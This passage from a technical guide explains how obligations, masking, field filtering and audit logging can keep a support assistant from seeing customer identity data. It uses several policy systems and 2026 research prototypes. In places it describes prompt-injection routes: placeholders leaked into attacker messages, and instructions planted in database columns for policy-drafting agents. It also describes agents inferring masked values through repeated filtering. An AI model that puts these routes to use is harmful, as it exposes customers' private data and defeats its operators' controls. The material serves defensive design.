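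Missing information can also cause redactions to be skipped. Suppose the privacy policy applies only when the request names an agent, but the assistant is impersonating Dana, so the request doesn't name one. Unless the policy marks the agent's name as required, the engine treats it as an empty value, finds no match and skips the policy. The support policy still permits the request, so the assistant receives everything. It would be safer to attach the redactions to the outermost policy for the gateway that agents use, so that every Permit there includes them.

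XACML collects obligations but doesn't resolve conflicts between them. If one policy requires the enforcement point to mask the email address and another requires it to remove the address, the enforcement point receives both instructions. The company has to decide in advance which one takes precedence, and the stricter one is the obvious choice. A separate proposal from OASIS aims to make obligations easier to manage by having a dedicated component determine them, apart from the access decision.

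The engine may also never receive a policy that applies to the request. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an action governed by two policies, one that permits it and one that denies it. If another component supplies only the permissive policy, the engine correctly returns "allow" based on incomplete information. A missing redaction policy would be harder to notice, because the decision would be Permit with or without it.

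Wang and colleagues propose keeping an independent list of required policies and checking each decision against it. They tested a version of this check with two policy engines, but a later review found that the checker could still admit a payment request after somebody removed a required field. The tests had missed this fault, and the reference implementation used to verify the checker had it too.

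### The same decision in AuthZEN, OPA and Cedar

Many newer systems don't use XACML. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a common interface through which an enforcement point can query different policy engines. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group developed it, and the foundation's members approved it in January 2026 by 81 votes to one, with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026).

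An AuthZEN response must contain a decision, either `true` or `false`. It may also contain a `context` object, which can hold obligations, but the specification leaves their format and meaning to implementers. If the enforcement point can't interpret the context of a `true` decision, it "MAY" reject the decision. An enforcement point therefore still conforms if it reads `true`, ignores the instruction to remove the identity number and releases the whole record. Dana's company would have to add a stricter rule itself. For example, the enforcement point could list its capabilities in each request, which the interface allows, and the policy could refuse any request that doesn't list masking.

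AuthZEN also lets an enforcement point ask several questions at once, so it could ask about each field separately:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "dana" },
  "action": { "name": "read" },
  "context": { "agent": "ticket-assistant" },
  "evaluations": [
    { "resource": { "type": "field", "id": "4412/ticket_text" } },
    { "resource": { "type": "field", "id": "4412/email" } },
    { "resource": { "type": "field", "id": "4412/national_id" } }
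  ]
}
```

The answers would be `true`, `false` and `false`, and an error on any field would count as `false`. If the enforcement point releases only the fields marked `true`, it needs no obligation to remove the others. But a yes-or-no answer can't express "mask", so the assistant would get either the full email address or nothing.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose policy engine whose rules are in Rego. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, note that applications can request structured decisions from it. A Rego policy can therefore return a list of obligations along with its answer:

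```rego
package tickets

default allow := false
allow if input.user.region == input.record.region

obligations contains {"do": "remove", "field": "national_id"} if allow
obligations contains {"do": "mask", "field": "email"} if allow
obligations contains {"do": "log"} if allow
```

An enforcement point that queries OPA for everything under `tickets` gets the decision and the obligations, but if it queries only `tickets/allow`, it gets `true` with no sign that obligations exist.

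Cedar is a more restricted language, in which each policy permits or forbids a request and the default is to deny. It returns allow or deny, together with the identifiers of the policies that determined the result. An author can add labels called annotations to a policy, such as `@obligation("remove:national_id")`. Cedar ignores annotations when it makes a decision, but the enforcement point can look up the policies identified in the result and act on their annotations.

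| System | Where the instruction to remove the number goes | What happens if the enforcement point doesn't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| XACML 3.0 | An obligation in the decision | It must refuse access, unless it is permit-biased |
| AuthZEN | The optional `context` object | It may refuse access or go ahead |
| OPA | Output designed by the policy's author | The company has to write the rule |
| Cedar | An annotation on the policy | The company has to write the rule |

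### Do Rego and Cedar lack obligations?

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) claims that Rego and Cedar have no obligation construct. It argues that to express a duty in either language, a policy author has to write a separate rule that checks whether something happened earlier, such as the writing of a log entry, and connect it to the access rule by hand.

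The claim is correct about the languages themselves, since neither has a built-in statement that means "the enforcement point must do this". But the Rego policy above carries all three of Dana's obligations without any check on earlier events, and Cedar's annotations can carry them with more work. Redaction depends on whether the enforcement point carries out the instruction, and that is determined by code outside the policy language. The same is true of XACML, although XACML specifies what should happen when the enforcement point can't comply.

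The paper's abstract also groups XACML with systems that handle only permission and prohibition. Its discussion of related work is more precise and says that XACML has obligations but doesn't track them over time. That criticism is stronger, and it applies to Rego and Cedar too. In all three systems, an obligation is part of a single response, and no list is kept of duties that somebody still has to perform.

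### Duties that come due later

The enforcement point can remove an identity number before it releases the record. If the removal fails, it can withhold the record, so nobody has to follow up. But if the obligation is to tell the privacy officer within a day, the assistant may already have read the record when the deadline passes. The company can't undo the access, so it needs to know who must send the notification, when it is due and whether it was sent.

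Joshi and colleagues built a prototype called AgenticRei that tracks such duties. In one example, a policy lets an agent install software on a company machine but requires a notice to the chief information security officer. The system works in four steps:

1. Ordinary software intercepts the agent's action and identifies who wants to do what to which resource.
2. A policy engine outside the language model permits the installation and returns the duty to notify the officer.
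3. An obligation manager records the duty and its deadline before the agent receives the result of its action.
4. If nobody performs the duty in time, the manager raises an alert.

A policy can also waive a duty. In the paper's banking example, an agent that makes a large payment must file a report within 15 days, unless the other party belongs to an exempt class. The full check, including any duties, took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements on one machine.

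AgenticRei records the duty reliably, but it passes the duty to the agent as text and relies on the agent to carry it out. An agent that forgets, or that follows an injected instruction, may never send the notice, and the company would find out only after the deadline. This method also wouldn't work for redaction, because the agent would receive the identity number along with the instruction to remove it. Dana's company should have the enforcement point perform redactions and, where possible, have ordinary software send the notices.

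The manager also needs evidence that somebody performed the duty. The agent's own statement is weak evidence, so Joshi and colleagues propose that the officer's system issue a signed receipt, which the manager would store with the duty. An auditor could then list every duty from a given month with its deadline and receipt. Joshi and colleagues describe this as ongoing work, and the prototype only simulates checking signed credentials.

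Wu and colleagues use the term "evidence obligation" for proof that the system must have before it allows an action. If an assistant needed the identity number for a fraud investigation, for example, the proof might be the privacy officer's approval. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence doesn't satisfy the obligation. Local policies can add requirements to a central policy but can't remove or weaken any. An approved action receives a grant that works only once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded.

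### Duties over classes of fields

An obligation that names `national_id` protects only that field. If the company later adds a passport number, somebody has to remember to update the policy. An obligation that covers a class of fields, such as "remove all identity data", would protect the new field as soon as somebody put it in that class.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) applies this idea to data-sharing agreements between organisations. The agreements use the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which can state duties such as anonymising data before release. But ODRL doesn't specify what software should perform them. The connector software that Lee and Lee studied decides whether a transfer may happen but doesn't alter the contents.

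The test document is a certificate of origin, a trade document with three classes of fields. F0 holds public facts such as the country of origin, F1 holds quantities and values, and F2 holds the identities of the exporter, the recipient and the producer. The agreement includes a duty to anonymise F2, which here means removing those fields. A compiler turns the duty into a constraint on the tool, and a gateway applies it to the tool's output before the model receives anything. The standard vocabulary had no term for such a duty, so the paper adds one and confirms that it remained intact through a real negotiation between two connectors.

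In a test of 105 cases with protected values in named fields, the values reached the data bound for the model every time when only a prompt stated the duty. They also got through every time when the system only hid tools the agent wasn't allowed to use, because the agent was allowed to use the tool in these cases. With the compiled constraint, the values got through in none of the cases.

Nine model configurations then ran behind the gateway. With only the prompt, three never repeated a protected value in their answers, even though every one had received it. A test that checked only the answers would have counted those three as safe.

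The constraint failed when the protected value was outside the named fields, in places such as free text. The value got through in all seven such cases where the authors could measure exposure. Dana's assistant would have the same problem if customer 4412 had typed the identity number into a ticket. The gateway would remove the `national_id` field but pass on the ticket text with the number in it.

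Asking for a fresh decision at every tool call also added about 20 milliseconds per call on the test system, or roughly a second over a plan of 50 steps. Reusing decisions for five seconds removed almost all the delay, but the system then permitted 99 more decisions after the agreement had ended. A reused decision would also keep its old obligations, so a new redaction rule wouldn't take effect until the stored decision expired.

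### Who writes the policy

Companies increasingly use agents to draft policies and to sort data into classes. Lee and Lee warn of an "authorship hazard" when agents write the rules that limit agents. A drafting agent may read column names and sample values from a database, where an attacker could plant an instruction. Lee and Lee hold that an agent may draft a policy but may never put one into force. In their design, a person approves the draft, and the approval works only once and only for that exact draft.

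The person approving a change may not realise what it does. Suppose an agent proposes moving `national_id` from "identity data" to "reference numbers". Omar, who is accountable for the assistant, might think this only corrects a label. The enforcement point would still remove identity data, as the policy requires, but that category would no longer include the identity number.

Lee and Lee tested 90 changes to an agreement in a model of the policy system, checking each against 344,512 possible requests. Six of the changes only moved a field to a less sensitive class. Each of the six caused the system to allow requests it had previously refused and reduced the duty to anonymise from three fields to two. A checker that compared the old and new policy text missed all six because the text was the same. When they treated any change of class as a change of policy, the checker sent all six for review.

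Joshi and colleagues see the same feature as an advantage. In AgenticRei, adding a type of record to a protected class applies every rule about that class to it, without editing the rules. This makes the classification part of the policy, so anyone who can change the classification can also weaken the redactions.

Reviewing these changes requires staff. In Lee and Lee's simulations, a central team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 organisations, depending mainly on how many drafts each organisation submitted. Lee and Lee didn't measure how often an approver would recognise a harmful change of class.

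## How fields are withheld from an agent

An obligation to mask an email address doesn't specify how much of the address stays visible or which software hides it. Suppose customer 4412 is Marta Silva, whose `national_id` field contains 482913067. One of her open tickets reads: "Exports have failed since Monday. My ID is 482913067." A rule about the `national_id` field doesn't cover the copy of the number in the ticket.

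### Removing, masking and replacing values

| Operation | What the assistant receives | What the operation guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the field | A record without `national_id` | The field's value is absent from this response |
| Mask it fully | `******` | The field's value is absent from this response |
| Mask it partly | `mXXX@XXXX.com` | Some characters are absent, but may be easy to guess |
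| Replace it with a reversible placeholder | `EMAIL_1` | The value is absent, but software with the key can restore it |
| Match patterns in free text | "My ID is [removed]." | Nothing, because matching is best effort |

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) claim in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that a value is absent only when software has dropped the field or masked it fully. Even then, the value is absent only from that field in that response, and it may still arrive in another field or through a later call.

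Masks can mislead an agent when the field isn't text. According to Microsoft's *Dynamic data masking*, the default mask in SQL Server turns a number into 0 and a date into 1 January 1900. In its example of a random mask, a discount code of 10 becomes 91, and the next query would produce a new number. An assistant could report any of these values as a fact about the customer, and dropping the field avoids that mistake.

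A partial mask leaves a value easier to guess than a full mask does. Microsoft's *Masking Sensitive Data in Azure SQL* (2026) presents column masking as especially valuable for databases that agents reach through MCP, and its example shows the last four digits of a US Social Security number. The five hidden digits have at most 100,000 possible values, compared with a billion for all nine. Agents can also infer hidden values from context, as in trials by Millstone and colleagues where they worked out a few hidden email addresses from a visible name and the company's usual address format.

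A reversible placeholder keeps more of a value's usefulness. If the same address always becomes `EMAIL_1`, the assistant can tell that two tickets came from one person without learning the address. It can also draft a reply to `EMAIL_1`, and the host can insert the real address when sending it. But the host should restore this placeholder only in the recipient field. If it restores every placeholder, an injected instruction can leak the address by getting the model to write `EMAIL_1` in the body of a message to an attacker.

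Of these operations, only pattern matching can find the number in Marta's ticket. A rule for nine consecutive digits would catch it, but not if she had typed "482 913 067". A looser rule might also remove order numbers that Dana needs.

### Four places to apply them

| Place | Information available there | What can get through | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Columns, roles and the session's identity | Copies in unmasked columns, and sensitive text in ordinary ones | Administrators, and the way the session identifies an agent |
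| Tool boundary | The agent, the tool call and the whole response | Fields missing from the schema, and data that arrives by another route | The boundary software and its description of each tool |
| Serialization | Column names and values in every tool's results | Columns with uninformative names, and free text | That every result passes through the same function |
| Text bound for the model provider | Everything in the model's input, including Dana's own words | Values without a recognisable form | The detector, and that every call to the model passes through it |

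### In the database

Snowflake's *Understanding Column-level Security* describes how the cloud data platform masks data inside a database. An administrator writes a masking policy and attaches it to a column. The stored data stays the same. When somebody runs a query, Snowflake rewrites it to replace the column with the policy's expression. The policy might show support staff a full phone number and analysts only the last four digits.

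A policy can also check whether an agent is running the query, using a function described in Snowflake's *IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED*. For Marta's identity number, it might look like this:

```sql
CREATE MASKING POLICY hide_id_from_agents
  AS (val STRING) RETURNS STRING ->
  CASE
    WHEN SYS_CONTEXT('SNOWFLAKE$CURRENT',
         'IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED')::BOOLEAN
      THEN '******'
    ELSE val
  END;
```

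This policy reveals the number whenever Snowflake fails to recognise an agent. According to Snowflake's *Agent identity*, an agent acting for a user is recognised only if it connects by a supported route, such as a token exchange that marks the actor as an agent. A programmatic access token alone doesn't qualify. If Dana's assistant connected with only that token, the policy would treat it as Dana and return the full number. The company would also have to block the unsupported routes.

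Snowflake applies the mask wherever a query mentions the column, including in filters and joins. This stops people from discovering hidden values with cleverly written queries, but it also breaks some legitimate ones. If the assistant searches for `marta.silva@example.com`, Snowflake compares that address with `******` and finds no match. If the assistant joins two tables on masked email columns, and the mask is a fixed string, every row in one table matches every row in the other.

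By contrast, SQL Server filters on the real values even when it masks them in the results. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a user searches for salaries between 99,999 and 100,001. The results display each salary as 0, but the user learns that the two people listed earn 100,000. An agent that can write its own queries could find a nine-digit identity number one digit at a time, in at most 90 attempts. Microsoft says masking protects against accidental exposure, not against someone determined to infer the data. The 2026 post lists "Applications cannot bypass it" among the reasons masking is safe, which is less careful than Microsoft's description.

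Copying data out of a masked column or changing the column's policy can also expose the real values. In Snowflake, a role that can read those values may copy them into a column that has no policy, where anyone with access to the table can read them. An administrator who removes one policy before setting another leaves the column exposed in between, but can avoid this by replacing the policy in a single statement.

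Database masking covers every application that queries the table, including tools written later. It also keeps the full values from reaching those tools' code.

### At the tool boundary

Software at the tool boundary receives each call before it reaches the backend and each response before it reaches the agent. It can therefore use information that a database may lack, such as the tool the agent called and the arguments it passed.

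Microsoft's SQL MCP Server is a fairly simple version. According to Microsoft's *What is SQL MCP Server?*, a configuration file lists the tables an agent may use and the fields each role may read. The agent calls tools such as `read_records`, and the server writes the database query. Microsoft chose not to let models write SQL because their output varies and their most complex queries are the most likely to contain subtle errors. This restriction also makes masked values harder for the agent to guess, though it could still guess them if a tool accepted filters on a masked column. The company could exclude `national_id` altogether from the role Dana's assistant uses.

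Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, separates three checks that such software should make outside the language model: whether the user may access this customer, whether the user may use this data source, and which fields to mask.

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a system built by Millstone and colleagues, combines these checks with changes to the request and the response. "Out-of-band" means enforcement happens outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't select or edit the policy. The released prototype is a web proxy tested with imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow.

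OBPE uses two policies. The party responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. An agent policy can then narrow this for one agent. The rules are in Cedar, with annotations for the changes that Cedar itself can't make. A rule in the agent policy for Dana's assistant could look like this:

```cedar
@id("customers_for_ticket_summary")
@transform("allow_with_field_strip")
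@field_group("ticket_summary")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"ticket-assistant",
  action == Action::"list",
  resource is Customer
);
```

The `ticket_summary` group lists the fields to keep. OBPE collects annotations from every rule that permits the call, so a redaction still applies even if another rule matches first. Under some of XACML's combining algorithms, the redaction can be lost in that case.

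### Dana's request in the OBPE pipeline

Suppose the assistant searches for customers called Silva, instead of using the customer's number, and asks for up to 500 results. OBPE would handle the call in eight steps.

1. **Bind identity.** The platform attaches the identity `ticket-assistant` to the call, outside the arguments that the model writes. If the model could supply the identity, it could avoid the assistant's policy and get everything the owner policy allows.
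2. **Decide.** The owner policy permits the search for records in Dana's region, and the agent policy doesn't forbid it. OBPE could also have refused the call or held it for a person's approval.
3. **Narrow the query.** OBPE adds the condition that the customer must be in the north region, and reduces the limit from 500 records to 20.
4. **Fetch.** The proxy sends the narrower query with a credential that the agent never receives. The support system returns three customers called Silva.
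5. **Filter records.** The agent policy covers only customers with open tickets, so OBPE discards two of the three.
6. **Remove fields.** OBPE keeps the fields that both policies list. The identity number and the region are not on both lists.
7. **Mask content.** OBPE masks most of the email address, then searches the ticket text for identity numbers.
8. **Clean the envelope.** The envelope is the information around the records, such as totals, page markers and error messages. OBPE corrects the total, which would otherwise reveal that two more customers matched.

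| Part of the response | From the support system | To the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Total matches | 3 | 1 |
| Customer number | 4412 | 4412 |
| Name | Marta Silva | Marta Silva |
| Plan | Business | Business |
| Region | north | *(absent)* |
| Email | marta.silva@example.com | mXXX@XXXX.com |
| National identity number | 482913067 | *(absent)* |
| Ticket text | Exports have failed since Monday. My ID is 482913067. | Exports have failed since Monday. My ID is [removed]. |

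The assistant still receives the customer number because it needs a way to refer to the record. OBPE allows this only if the schema marks the identifier as non-sensitive and the policies permit it.

Several of these steps would fail in a different order. OBPE has to decide whether to allow a call before it contacts the backend, because a call that changes something may be impossible to undo. It also has to filter records before it removes fields. If it removed the region first, a filter that compares each customer's region with Dana's would not work. The envelope comes last because the correct total depends on how many records remain after filtering.

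When the proxy adds a condition to a query, it also has to put brackets around the assistant's own conditions. Suppose the assistant asks for customers whose name is Silva *or* whose plan is Business, and the proxy appends "and region is north" without adding brackets. Most query languages apply "and" before "or", so the backend would return every Silva in every region. Millstone and colleagues require the connector, the component that translates between a tool and the policy, to refuse the call if it can't combine the conditions correctly.

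Masks need a fixed order because one can act on another's output. For example, `mXXX@XXXX.com` still looks like an email address, so a second email rule might alter it again. OBPE sorts the masks into a fixed order, lets a full mask override a partial one, and uses replacement text that can't trigger a later rule. Under these conditions and a few others, Millstone and colleagues prove that the order in which rules match doesn't affect the result and that an agent policy can't widen the access the owner's policy allows.

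The pipeline doesn't prevent every inference about hidden fields. If the assistant may filter on the email field, it can search for addresses containing "silva" and learn from the number of results whether it guessed correctly, as one agent did in the trials. Banning all filters on hidden fields would also disable legitimate rules, such as the one that limits Dana to her region. To avoid this, OBPE would need to distinguish a policy's conditions from the agent's, which the released version doesn't do.

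Masks can also overwrite real data when an agent saves a record. An assistant might read Marta's record, change her plan and save the whole record, replacing her real email address with `mXXX@XXXX.com`. SQL Server's masks don't prevent this, because a user who sees masked data can still update the column if they have write permission. OBPE can remove the email field from the update, but this is safe only if the backend leaves omitted fields unchanged instead of erasing them.

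### Where results are serialized

Serialization turns a tool's result into text that the software can send to the agent. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel-management system, shared by many hotels, that redacts fields at this step.

A stochastic deputy is a confused deputy that chooses unpredictably and receives instructions and data through the same channel. The design therefore gives it fewer choices. The tool for reading bookings has no argument that names a hotel, and the server takes the permitted hotels from a signed token. Code below the tools then restricts every table in a query to those hotels, including joined tables, because a booking at one hotel may link to a guest record that another hotel created.

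The system has several dozen tools, but a single function serializes all their results and masks the personal data in them. A new tool that selects an `email` column therefore gets the mask automatically. If each tool had to do its own masking, a developer could forget to add it to a new one.

The function uses column names to decide what to mask. It masks contact details and reduces dates of birth to a year. This will sometimes hide harmless data, such as a hotel's switchboard number in a column called `phone`, but Baig and colleagues prefer to err in that direction. They acknowledge that the function will also miss sensitive data in a column whose name doesn't indicate its contents. A developer could accidentally cause this by selecting `email AS contact`, because the serializer would receive only the new name.

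Guests' names stay visible because a front-desk manager who asks which guests are arriving today can't use a list of masked names. The paper argues that Saudi and European data protection law requires processing to be necessary for its purpose but doesn't require every identifier to be removed. By the same reasoning, Dana's assistant can show her Marta's name but doesn't need Marta's address to summarise a ticket.

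No setting, role or tool argument turns off the masking, and the tests check that plausible ones have no effect. Baig and colleagues expect that if a switch existed, somebody would eventually discover during an incident that the masking was off. They passed 500 randomly chosen production records through the serializer. It masked every phone number, shortened every date of birth, and left no run of six or more characters from an original phone number or email address.

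This arrangement requires more trust in the tools than database masking does, because the tools' code handles the full values first and could write them to a log. A tool that returns data by another path would also bypass the function, so the authors assume complete mediation, and each new version of the software has to satisfy that assumption.

### On the way to the model provider

The last opportunity to withhold a field comes when the host sends text to the model provider. A filter there can catch data that never came from a tool, such as an identity number that Dana pasted into her request. It can also cover tools that the company cannot change.

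A redaction filter may receive a record as one long passage of text. If the field labels are still there, the filter can use them. Otherwise, it has to recognise sensitive data by its form. An email address is easy to recognise. A customer's name or a description of an illness is much harder, and nine digits could be an identity number or an invoice number. The filter may also lack information about which person or policy the text relates to.

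It is therefore better to replace values while they still have labels, even when the aim is to keep them from the provider. For one set of trials, Baig and colleagues had the tool server replace hotel names and booking numbers with aliases before the results went to the model's provider. The aliases changed with each session, so the provider couldn't use them to link sessions. The server also withheld the tool for reading the guest registry.

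### How much to withhold

Hiding every field that might be sensitive would protect Marta but could leave Dana without a useful summary. How much to hide depends on the task. The assistant needs no contact details to summarise a complaint about exports. To find duplicate accounts, it needs to know whether two addresses match, so a consistent placeholder for each address would work better than `******`. To check an address that Marta says is wrong, it needs the address itself.

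A rule without exceptions handles the last case badly, because Dana would have to open the record in the ordinary support application. That seems acceptable if such cases are rare. SQL Server allows exceptions through a permission called UNMASK, which administrators have been able to grant for a single column since the 2022 version. But if Dana has that permission and the assistant impersonates her, the assistant has it too.

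Withholding data can also make an answer wrong. If Dana asks how many customers are called Silva, the assistant will reply that there is one, because it received one record and a total of one. Millstone and colleagues recognise that an agent may mistake a filtered result for a complete one, and that a warning may reveal that protected data exists. When a user is allowed to see only part of what they asked for, Ahmed suggests refusing, returning the permitted part with an explanation, or asking the user to narrow the request. A system could limit the leak by attaching the same notice to every response, saying that the results include only what the assistant may read. Dana would know not to rely on the count, and the notice would reveal nothing about any particular search.

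### Fields that nobody has labelled

A rule about identity numbers works only if the software can identify the fields that contain them. OBPE uses a schema that lists each tool's operations and fields and groups the fields by sensitivity. Millstone and colleagues warn that an action or field missing from the schema leaves a gap in the policy. For example, a new `passport_no` field would leave a gap until somebody added it to the schema.

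Most tools don't provide a schema for their output, and MCP had no way to declare one until a revision in mid-2025. A company that wants to govern an existing MCP server without a schema therefore has to change the server or put software in front of it that supplies one. Somebody then has to keep that schema consistent with what the server returns.

If the system uses a list of fields to hide, an unlabelled field such as `passport_no` reaches the model. If it uses a list of fields to release, the field is withheld until somebody adds it to the list. The likely failure is then an incomplete summary, which Dana may notice and report, whereas she probably wouldn't notice an extra field in the model's input.

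Database products offer both approaches. In Snowflake's *Attribute-based access control (ABAC) using tag-based policies*, an administrator attaches a mask for agents to a tag and puts the tag on a group of tables, whose columns all inherit the tag. A new column could then be masked without anybody labelling it. DBTA's *Oracle Showcases its Deep Data Security Solution* reports that Oracle's Deep Data Security denies access unless a policy grants it. The product also combines a user's roles with "or", so giving Dana another role can only increase what she may read. According to Oracle's *Fine-Grained Data Authorization*, the application attaches the user's identity and context to the database connection, so the right columns stay hidden only if it attaches the right person's identity and context.

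Some fields have no fixed contents to label. A support system may let staff add "custom fields" to a record, with any name and any value. Millstone and colleagues would require either a finite list of permitted entries for such a field or software that treats the whole field as opaque. Free text has a similar problem, and Lee and Lee's gateway also failed on it because the label `ticket_text`, though accurate, doesn't indicate that the text contains the number.

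A complete schema can still be wrong. Baig and colleagues kept a handwritten list of the tables that tools could use, with a few facts about each. When they first checked the list against the live database, they found three incorrect entries. In one, a table was listed as removing deleted rows, but it only marked them as deleted, so the tools had been returning records that users thought were gone. The check now runs with every test of the software.

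## What the audit log records

Suppose Marta Silva writes to Dana's company on 10 March 2027. She has heard that the support team uses an AI assistant, and she asks whether her national identity number ever reached the company that runs the model. Dana's company can't answer from its redaction policy alone, because a mask may have failed or a call may have bypassed the gateway. It needs an audit record, a log entry that shows who did what to which resource, when, under whose authority and with what result.

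### One record for one read

The enforcement point is the best component to write this record because it handles the request, the policy engine's decision and the backend's response, whereas the engine's log stops at the decision. The entry for the assistant's read of record 4412 could look like this:

| Entry | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsoring user | `dana` | Whose permissions did the agent use? |
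| Agent instance | `ticket-assistant`, version 2.4, run 7f3a | Which running copy made the call? |
| Delegation chain | `dana` → `ticket-assistant` | Did the job pass through other agents? |
| Action | read | Did the agent change anything? |
| Resource | customer 4412 | Whose data did it open? |
| Fields returned | customer number, name, plan, ticket text, email (partly masked) | What could enter the model's input? |
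| Fields withheld | `national_id`, `region` | What did the gateway keep back? |
| Policy version | `support-privacy` 17 | Which rules applied that day? |
| Decision | Permit, with obligations | What did the policy engine answer? |
| Obligations performed | removed `national_id`; masked `email`; removed one number from ticket text | Did the enforcement point follow its instructions? |
| Time | 5 December 2026, 12:00:04 UTC | Were the token and Dana's permission still valid? |
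| Outcome | one record released | Did any data leave the support system? |
| Correlation identifier | `task-88213` | Which other calls belong to the same request? |

The entries about fields and obligations are the useful ones for Marta. They show that the gateway removed the `national_id` field and one number from her ticket, but not whether it found every copy. If she had typed the number with spaces and the pattern had missed it, the log would record no removals from the ticket text, just as it would for a ticket without a number.

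Recording the policy version is useful only if the company keeps the old versions and the field classifications that applied at the time. Lee and Lee's tests of reclassified fields showed that a redaction can weaken while the policy's text stays the same. The company should also keep the history of its agent register, so that an investigator can see that Omar was accountable for the assistant in December even if somebody else has since taken over.

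*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes an architecture for enforcing rules on agents. Its records should let an auditor tell, for every action, which constraints applied, where the system checked them, what the result was and how the system responded. Besanson built a prototype that checks this automatically. Dana's company could run a similar check to find any customer record released under version 17 without an entry for removing `national_id`. The check compares behaviour with the written rules, so if the policy omitted passport numbers, a log showing that they were repeatedly released would still pass.

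A log can also reveal a pattern that no single decision would. If the assistant reads 900 customer records in an afternoon, the policy engine may correctly permit each read. In the work they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that uses an agent's original task to limit the total information it gathers, so for now somebody has to add up the reads afterwards.

### The same read under impersonation

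If the assistant had used Dana's own credential, the support system's log might contain only this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T12:00:04Z",
  "system": "support",
  "source": "10.2.0.14",
  "user": "dana",
  "action": "read",
  "resource": "customer/4412",
  "result": "success"
}
```

An investigator would probably conclude from the log entry that Dana opened the record herself, even though nothing in the entry is false. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own. If the assistant opened something it shouldn't have, Dana can't show that it wasn't her. An employee who did misuse a record could also easily blame the assistant.

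The host may keep its own log of tool calls, and an investigator could try to match its times against the audit log. A match is weak evidence if the host is the software under suspicion, and ambiguous if Dana was using the support system at the same time. With delegation, the token identifies both parties through its actor claim, and the enforcement point can copy both names into the record.

Some agents operate a web browser as a person would. South points out that these agents bypass the authorization controls on a service's programming interface, so the support system receives what look like Dana's clicks. When a team shares an assistant in a chat channel, several people with different permissions may contribute to one task, and no popular protocol supports agents shared in this way. The company would have to decide whose name to record under "sponsoring user". The person who typed the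 request seems the natural choice, provided the agent uses only that person's permissions.

### The attribution gap

A log entry that names the agent may not identify the person it was acting for. Suppose the assistant again asks a translation agent to fetch and translate Marta's Portuguese ticket, but this time the translation agent calls the support system with a token issued in its own name. The token is valid, the agent is registered and the policy lets it read tickets. The log correctly records that `translation-agent` read customer 4412. But it contains nothing about Dana, and the translation agent may be working for 40 other people at the time.

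Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that services can authenticate but nobody can trace to a task that a human authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it looks legitimate. It passes every check, while a call without a valid token fails and may set off an alert.

The gap is hard to close afterward for three reasons. First, agents run at the same time and write logs in different formats, and their clocks may not be synchronized, so matching entries is partly guesswork. Second, intermediate agents may shorten or drop the context. Dana asked for a summary of one customer's open tickets, but the translation agent may have received only "translate ticket 9". Third, every log in the chain must be kept until somebody needs it. If an outside translation company deletes its logs after 30 days, Dana's company may be unable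 to reconstruct the chain, even if it keeps its own logs for years.

A correlation identifier helps match records and is easy to add, but it doesn't prove that they belong to the same task, because an agent that can write the identifier can copy one from another task. The host should therefore attach `task-88213` outside the model's output, and the authorization server should include it in the signed token, so that a compromised agent can't label its own reads as part of Dana's request.

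### How the record compares with existing formats

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue for US government systems that other organisations also use, contains the best-known official list of what an audit record should include. It requires records to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects involved. An auditor could plausibly accept the impersonation entry above as covering all six. A strict reader would object that the entry doesn't identify the agent, which is one of the subjects involved, but the software that wrote the entry had no way to identify it.

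NIST suggests recording which access rules the system applied, but only as optional additional information. The closest match to Dana's obligations in NIST's catalogue is a control for moving information between security domains. It requires the system to record each filtering action and its result, partly so that people can later work out why a message's content changed. NIST also lets organisations choose which events to log. For example, a system that could record every file access might do so only in specific circumstances, to protect performance. If Dana's company made that choice for reads, the log would have no entry for 5 December. NIST has proposed adaptations of the catalogue for single agents and for systems of several agents.

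The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard describes where things came from, using entities (such as a record), activities (such as a read) and agents, a word that in PROV includes people. One of its relations, `actedOnBehalfOf`, expresses delegation. In simplified form, the translation job would be:

```text
actedOnBehalfOf(ticket-assistant, dana, task-88213)
actedOnBehalfOf(translation-agent, ticket-assistant, task-88213)
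wasAssociatedWith(read-4412, translation-agent)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, ticket-9)
```

Surapani and colleagues note that following the `actedOnBehalfOf` links from end to end gives the delegation chain. This works for Dana's request because each link also includes the task. PROV makes the task optional, and without it the chain becomes unreliable. If the assistant also works for a colleague named Priya, the links would lead from the translation agent to both women, and a reader couldn't tell which of them wanted Marta's ticket.

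PROV can also record that the summary drew on ticket 9, which the audit record does not show. If an email address turned up in a message to the wrong customer, an investigator could follow links like this to trace the address back to its source. But a task with dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces a very large graph, so Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full detail for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest.

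Google Cloud's documented audit format is closer to what a company would use in practice. Its entries contain the method (`methodName`), the resource (`resourceName`), the caller (`principalEmail`), the permission the service checked and whether it granted it, and a status. When a caller borrows the identity of a service account (an account for software), `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` lists the identities behind it in order. If an agent logs in with the service account's own key, that list is empty. For most Google Cloud services, logging of data reads is off until an administrator turns it on.

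| In Dana's record | NIST's required content | PROV | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, agent and chain | Identities involved | `actedOnBehalfOf` | `principalEmail`, `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` |
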